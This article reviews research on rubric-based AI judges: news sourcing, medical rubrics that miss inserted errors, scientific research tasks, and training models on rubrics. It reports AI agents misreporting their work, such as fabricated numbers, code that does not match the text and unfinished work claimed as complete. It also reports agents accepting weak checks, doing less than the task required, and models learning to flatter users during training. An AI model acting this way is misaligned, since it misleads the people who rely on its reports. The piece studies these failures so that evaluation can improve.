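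Other experts, most of whom had not helped write the standards, then labeled a set of AI answers. A senior expert settled disagreements, and the team rewrote any standard that kept causing them. The team then froze the standards and changed only the judge, so that no one could make the judge look better by redefining what it was supposed to find.

The first application was news. For source quality, the judge puts each source that an answer cites into one of six categories, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. The Russian broadcaster RT gets a flag, but the BBC doesn't, because it is editorially independent. For neutrality, the judge follows a flowchart that starts with the type of question. If a user asks for a one-sided argument, a model that writes one counts as neutral, and a model that refuses does not. The table shows the results on answers that the team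 had kept aside for testing:

| Judgment | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | 95% confidence interval | Judge against the experts' final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled or not | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 | 0.79 |

F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect judge scores 1. Forum AI aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67 and an F1 above 0.70. Only political lean missed the target, though the intervals for state control and neutrality also extend below it. State-controlled outlets were rare in the test, so a few disagreements could change the state control figure a lot. On an earlier set of answers, the experts' alpha for state control was 0.93.

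These are good results for judgments that people often argue about. But Goldfarb and colleagues also conclude that the judge matches experts about as well as experts match each other, and the table can't support that. Agreement between experts is measured with alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, while the judge is scored with F1, which doesn't. The two experts also had to match each other, while the judge had to match labels that a senior expert had already cleaned up. Comparing the two would require at least calculating the same statistic for both.

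### How much did the expert input add?

Forum AI also compared its judge of source quality with two judges built without expert input. It gave the coding agents Claude Code and Codex a short description of the task and some example answers, and had each build a judge. The expert-guided judge also used Claude Code.

| Measure | With experts | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources as experts do (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
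| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole responses as experts do (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in a response's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The expert-guided judge did much better on every measure, but it had advantages over the other two agents. Its builders revised it repeatedly against the experts' labels, while the other agents saw no labels and had one round of revision. The definition of a bad source also came from the experts' standards, and the other agents had no way of knowing that it included commercial content, for example. The comparison shows that a judge does better when someone tells it what to look for and corrects its mistakes, but not that this takes hundreds of hours of interviews. Forum AI could test whether the interviews are needed by giving two judges the same labels and the same number of revisions,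 but giving only one of them the standards from the interviews.

A company choosing between two models would care most about whole responses, but even the expert-guided judge reached a correlation of only 0.37 on them, possibly because a response's score is the average of its citations' scores. If most responses cite a similar mix of sources, their averages will be so close that small errors will change their order. Averages also leave out anything an expert might say about the sourcing as a whole, such as that the most important source is missing.

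### Agreement on criteria and agreement on totals

In *iRULER* (2026), by contrast, a judge that scored essays with a rubric agreed closely with two experienced teachers on the total score (a weighted kappa of 0.88) but less well on individual criteria (0.53 to 0.73). The teachers agreed well with each other on every criterion, so the criteria were probably clear enough. Errors on individual criteria can cancel out in the total, for example when a judge is a point too harsh on structure and a point too generous on evidence. These errors do little harm if a company only wants to rank essays, but they matter if a writer will use the scores to decide what to fix, or if failing one criterion means failing the whole task.

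Splitting broad criteria into yes-or-no questions may improve agreement. *RubricsTree* (2026) did this for AI agents that give health advice. The intraclass correlation between its automated scores and those of a panel of six experts was 0.88, compared with 0.29 for an existing method that gives broad overall scores. This supports the idea that some of the psychiatrists' disagreement about chatbot replies came from criteria that combined several questions.

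Some qualities are hard to assess this way. In *MATRI* (2026), which evaluated an assistant for maternal health, the judge agreed with experts about correctness less than the experts agreed with each other. Even the experts agreed little about the quality of communication, so the judge had no clear standard to match.

A criterion may also not apply to the answer being graded. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts checked a sample of rubric criteria against AI answers and judged that the criterion did not apply in about 13 to 15 percent of cases. In a rubric with 20 criteria, that would be about three per answer. A judge that can only choose pass or fail will grade those three arbitrarily.

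### What scientists thought after reading the papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, compared rubrics with experts' opinions of finished work. They asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to share unpublished ideas for following up their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into 15 tasks with rubrics, and the scientists edited the drafts line by line, making 112 changes. For example, one task originally required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. In the final version, the top standard is an improvement on at least four of the five, using no more than half the measurements.

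Nine AI agents then did the research and wrote 135 papers. None of the papers met every condition. To check the grading, the researchers gave the author of each original paper three of the AI papers without revealing which agent had written them. The scientists answered questions about each one, and the researchers divided the answers into separate criticisms. They then checked whether the rubric addressed each criticism and whether the automated judge had reached the same verdict on it. These counts follow from the percentages they published:

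| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | Addressed, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the scientist's goal | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| Major weaknesses that a reviewer would point out | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The published figure for major weaknesses, about 97 percent, is the average of the percentages for each original paper. The table counts every criticism equally, which lowers the figure slightly. The difference is larger for quality and impact (89 percent published, 75 percent in the table) because the rubrics missed a larger share of the criticisms on papers where the scientists made the most.

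The scientists had approved these rubrics before seeing any AI papers, yet the rubrics covered 94 percent of the major weaknesses, which suggests that experts can foresee most of what will go wrong. However, the judge disagreed with the scientist on some of the weaknesses the rubrics covered. Those, together with the weaknesses the rubrics missed, made up more than a fifth of the major weaknesses.

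The study also counts only faults that the scientists raised, so it doesn't show how often the judge faulted something they would have accepted. A very harsh judge would therefore do well on this test, and the perfect result in the first row is less surprising given that no paper met all the conditions.

The judge's mistakes about quality show what is hard to put into a rubric. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two criteria covered this, and the judge marked both as met with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several others. The paper did make those comparisons, but they didn't explain why the method took the form it did. Another scientist wrote that the papers "do not tell a story". Lee and colleagues conclude that a rubric can be used to check the conditions a scientist sets,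 but that experts still have to judge scientific merit.

Requiring a paper to meet every criterion also makes the result sensitive to small errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly fails 2 percent of criteria at random, a perfect paper facing 30 criteria has only a 55 percent chance of passing (0.98³⁰). The researchers had two models grade 52 papers four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5 percent of the papers the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, although Claude was more consistent on individual criteria. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra as the judge and required three of its four verdicts to agree before passing a criterion. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain why every paper failed, because even the best agent met only 84 percent of the scientists' criteria.

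### Mistakes that no criterion mentions

In medicine, a rubric can miss a mistake that its writers didn't think to check for. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They took AI answers to medical questions from three benchmarks and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis that the evidence didn't support, leaving the rest unchanged. They scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

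They summarized the results with the paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. If the original scored higher in 30 of 100 pairs, tied in 60 and scored lower in 10, the result would be 0.30 + 0.60/2 = 0.60. A rubric that didn't distinguish between the versions would get 0.50.

HealthBench, whose rubrics come from a large panel of clinicians, did best of the three, at 0.599. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11, was close to 0.50. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie.

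Clinical reviewers judged most of the errors to be serious. Two of the twelve reviewers examined each of the 117 sampled pairs, and in 80 percent of the reviews they said the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly that wrong doses and thresholds could do this, but the rubrics were particularly bad at detecting these errors. Someone writing a rubric can foresee that a model might fail to send a patient to the hospital, but can't list every number it might get wrong.

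A general criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" only partly solves the problem, because the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. On HealthBench, criteria written for a particular question separated the two versions better than criteria shared across questions (0.61 versus 0.54), and they helped most when they mentioned the specific fact the error changed.

Farrow and colleagues tried two other remedies. They first added criteria for the types of error they had inserted. This caught 91 percent of the fabricated evidence, but the judge also flagged some real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones it didn't recognize. They also had a model search the internet to check every claim in 380 pairs that had tied on the rubric. It flagged the inserted error in about 78 percent of the pairs, but also flagged at least one claim in 55 percent of the original answers. Some of those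 claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals, but a hospital would still need staff to check them all.

These percentages show that a high score on such a rubric is weak evidence that an answer is safe. Because artificial errors may be easier or harder to spot than models' natural errors, the percentages don't measure how often a medical AI makes mistakes that a rubric misses.

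### Complete answers, wrong content

The wording of a criterion can also reward mistakes. If a summary of a court case only has to state the remedy sought, it will get credit for stating the wrong one. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between including an item and getting it right. They collected 11 long writing tasks, such as summarizing court cases and writing clinical notes. Experts designed or validated a checklist for each task, and the researchers compared the content of the models' work with an expert's version.

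On average, every model produced something for at least two thirds of the required items, but the best model's F1 score for matching the expert's content was only 26.8 out of 100. For corporate sustainability reports, models that covered more of the checklist tended to have less accurate content. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but the difference between covering an item and getting it right still matters to anyone writing criteria.

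Experts may also grade by criteria they never wrote into the rubric, so a judge that follows the rubric will disagree with them. One way to find the missing criteria is to have experts give an overall verdict before they see the rubric, then ask them about the work on which their verdict and the rubric score differ most.

### Do standards for people fit AI?

Interviews about human work tend to leave out what every competent person does, so a rubric based on them may not check for it. For example, a scientist reading a colleague's draft doesn't usually ask whether the experiments took place. Lee and colleagues checked this with a separate integrity rubric, and 114 of the 135 AI papers failed it. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 described work as complete when it wasn't. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while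 six of the nine agents never passed.

Signs of quality in human work can also be misleading in AI work. A person who writes a thorough, well-organized report has usually understood the problem, because writing one takes time and training. An AI model can produce an equally polished report without that understanding, so experts who habitually reward polish may overrate it.

In *KWBench*, Maloo (2026) tested whether models notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. Most of the 223 tasks come from real incidents at work. In one, the model must write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behavior has driven colleagues away. The files mention, without comment, that the engineer once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and is the only person responsible for three critical systems. Maloo argues that the plan is therefore really a legal document. A conventional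 goal such as "participate in code reviews" would let the engineer claim in court that colleagues had refused to cooperate.

Maloo wrote the criteria by working backward from predictable mistakes like this one. Each task has about five mandatory criteria, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. In this example, every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models tested, passed 61 of 219 tasks (27.9 percent). On the tasks it failed, it met about 60 percent of the second-tier criteria, which cover qualities such as thorough analysis and use of the data. Without the mandatory criteria, many of these answers would have received respectable scores.

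These models are from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Maloo didn't give the tasks to people, so we also don't know how they would do. An employment lawyer might pass easily, or might object that some criteria reflect one opinion about how to write such a plan. Maloo says models can explain the relevant ideas when asked directly, but didn't repeat the tasks with a hint, so the failures could partly reflect difficulty solving the problem after noticing it.

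KWBench also shows a risk of building tests from expert interviews. Some of its files originally contained the expert's interpretation. One contract had a note calling its terms "Surprisingly loose", which gave away what the model was supposed to notice. Maloo rewrote such files to contain only the raw facts.

Other faults in AI work also occur in people's work. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 research projects by the AI agents. In 58, the agent accepted limited checks as proof that it had met broader requirements, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21, it did less than the task required, for example by running fewer experiments.

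In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the key findings. An employer would recognize these faults in a junior researcher, so a standard for people can also be useful for AI work. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own output. Epoch's result reflects one organization's expectations on a few tasks, but another employer would also want to measure AI work against its own expectations for its roles.

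### Criteria that change when people see the work

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners using a tool for building automated checks of AI output. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and redefine existing ones. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and argue that people cannot fully decide on their criteria before seeing what a model produces.

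Similarly, the scientists in Lee and colleagues' study could specify in advance whether a paper had to test four functions or five, but they raised many of their objections to its argument only after reading it. Lee and colleagues suggest turning such objections into new criteria.

Criteria can drift even if the first rubric was reasonable. For example, an expert who has only seen human work has had no reason to say that a report must not invent experiments. But drift may also make a rubric worse. After reading 50 mediocre answers, an expert may start to accept work they would have rejected at first, or become annoyed by a harmless phrase that keeps appearing.

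A company can freeze its standards, as Forum AI does, and still let them change over time. It can collect experts' reactions to new work, revise the rubric, and then freeze it for the next round of testing. It should also mix some old answers into each round without telling the experts. If they score those answers differently than before, either the standard has changed or their grading has become less consistent, and the company can ask them why before it compares new scores with old ones.

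### Training a model on the rubric

Companies can also use a rubric to train a model. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores each one, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This tends to improve whatever the rubric measures. It can improve or worsen other qualities, and will probably worsen any that conflict with something that earns points.

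Completeness and accuracy can conflict. Suppose a rubric gives points for covering more topics, and one in every 20 of the model's claims is false. An answer with ten claims will contain 0.5 errors on average, and one with 30 will contain 1.5. If nothing in the rubric detects false claims, training will favor the longer answer, which scores higher despite having three times as many errors on average. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models became more complete but less factual.

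Better scores on another rubric may not reveal the problem. According to Farrow and colleagues, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, two projects that generate rubrics automatically, improved models' scores on HealthBench by training on rubrics. But HealthBench's rubrics often miss serious errors. The gains show that the models cover more of what clinicians listed, but scores would have risen by much the same amount if the models had also started making more dosing mistakes.

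Models can also learn habits that please the judge without improving the answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that early in training their model learned to compliment users on their questions and praise its own answers. They added criteria that penalized both habits. This works once someone has noticed the habit, but some habits are harder to notice than flattery. In Meta's experiment, for example, the rubric score did not reflect the longer sentences.

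Criteria that don't apply to an answer add noise, because the model gets rewards or penalties for something irrelevant. The method in *RAR^2* drops criteria when the judge's verdicts on them appear unreliable, and it identified most of the criteria that experts considered inapplicable. A reliable verdict can still be wrong, though, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

Another option is to change the rubric during training. When training DR Tulu, an AI research agent, its developers had a language model write new criteria based on the agent's latest answers. This may catch habits that appear only after training begins, but the model writing the criteria can miss the same problems as the model in training. A company that trains on a rubric should therefore have experts regularly compare answers from before and after training, without seeing the scores or knowing which answers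 are newer. If the scores have risen but the experts don't prefer the newer answers, their reasons can reveal missing criteria.
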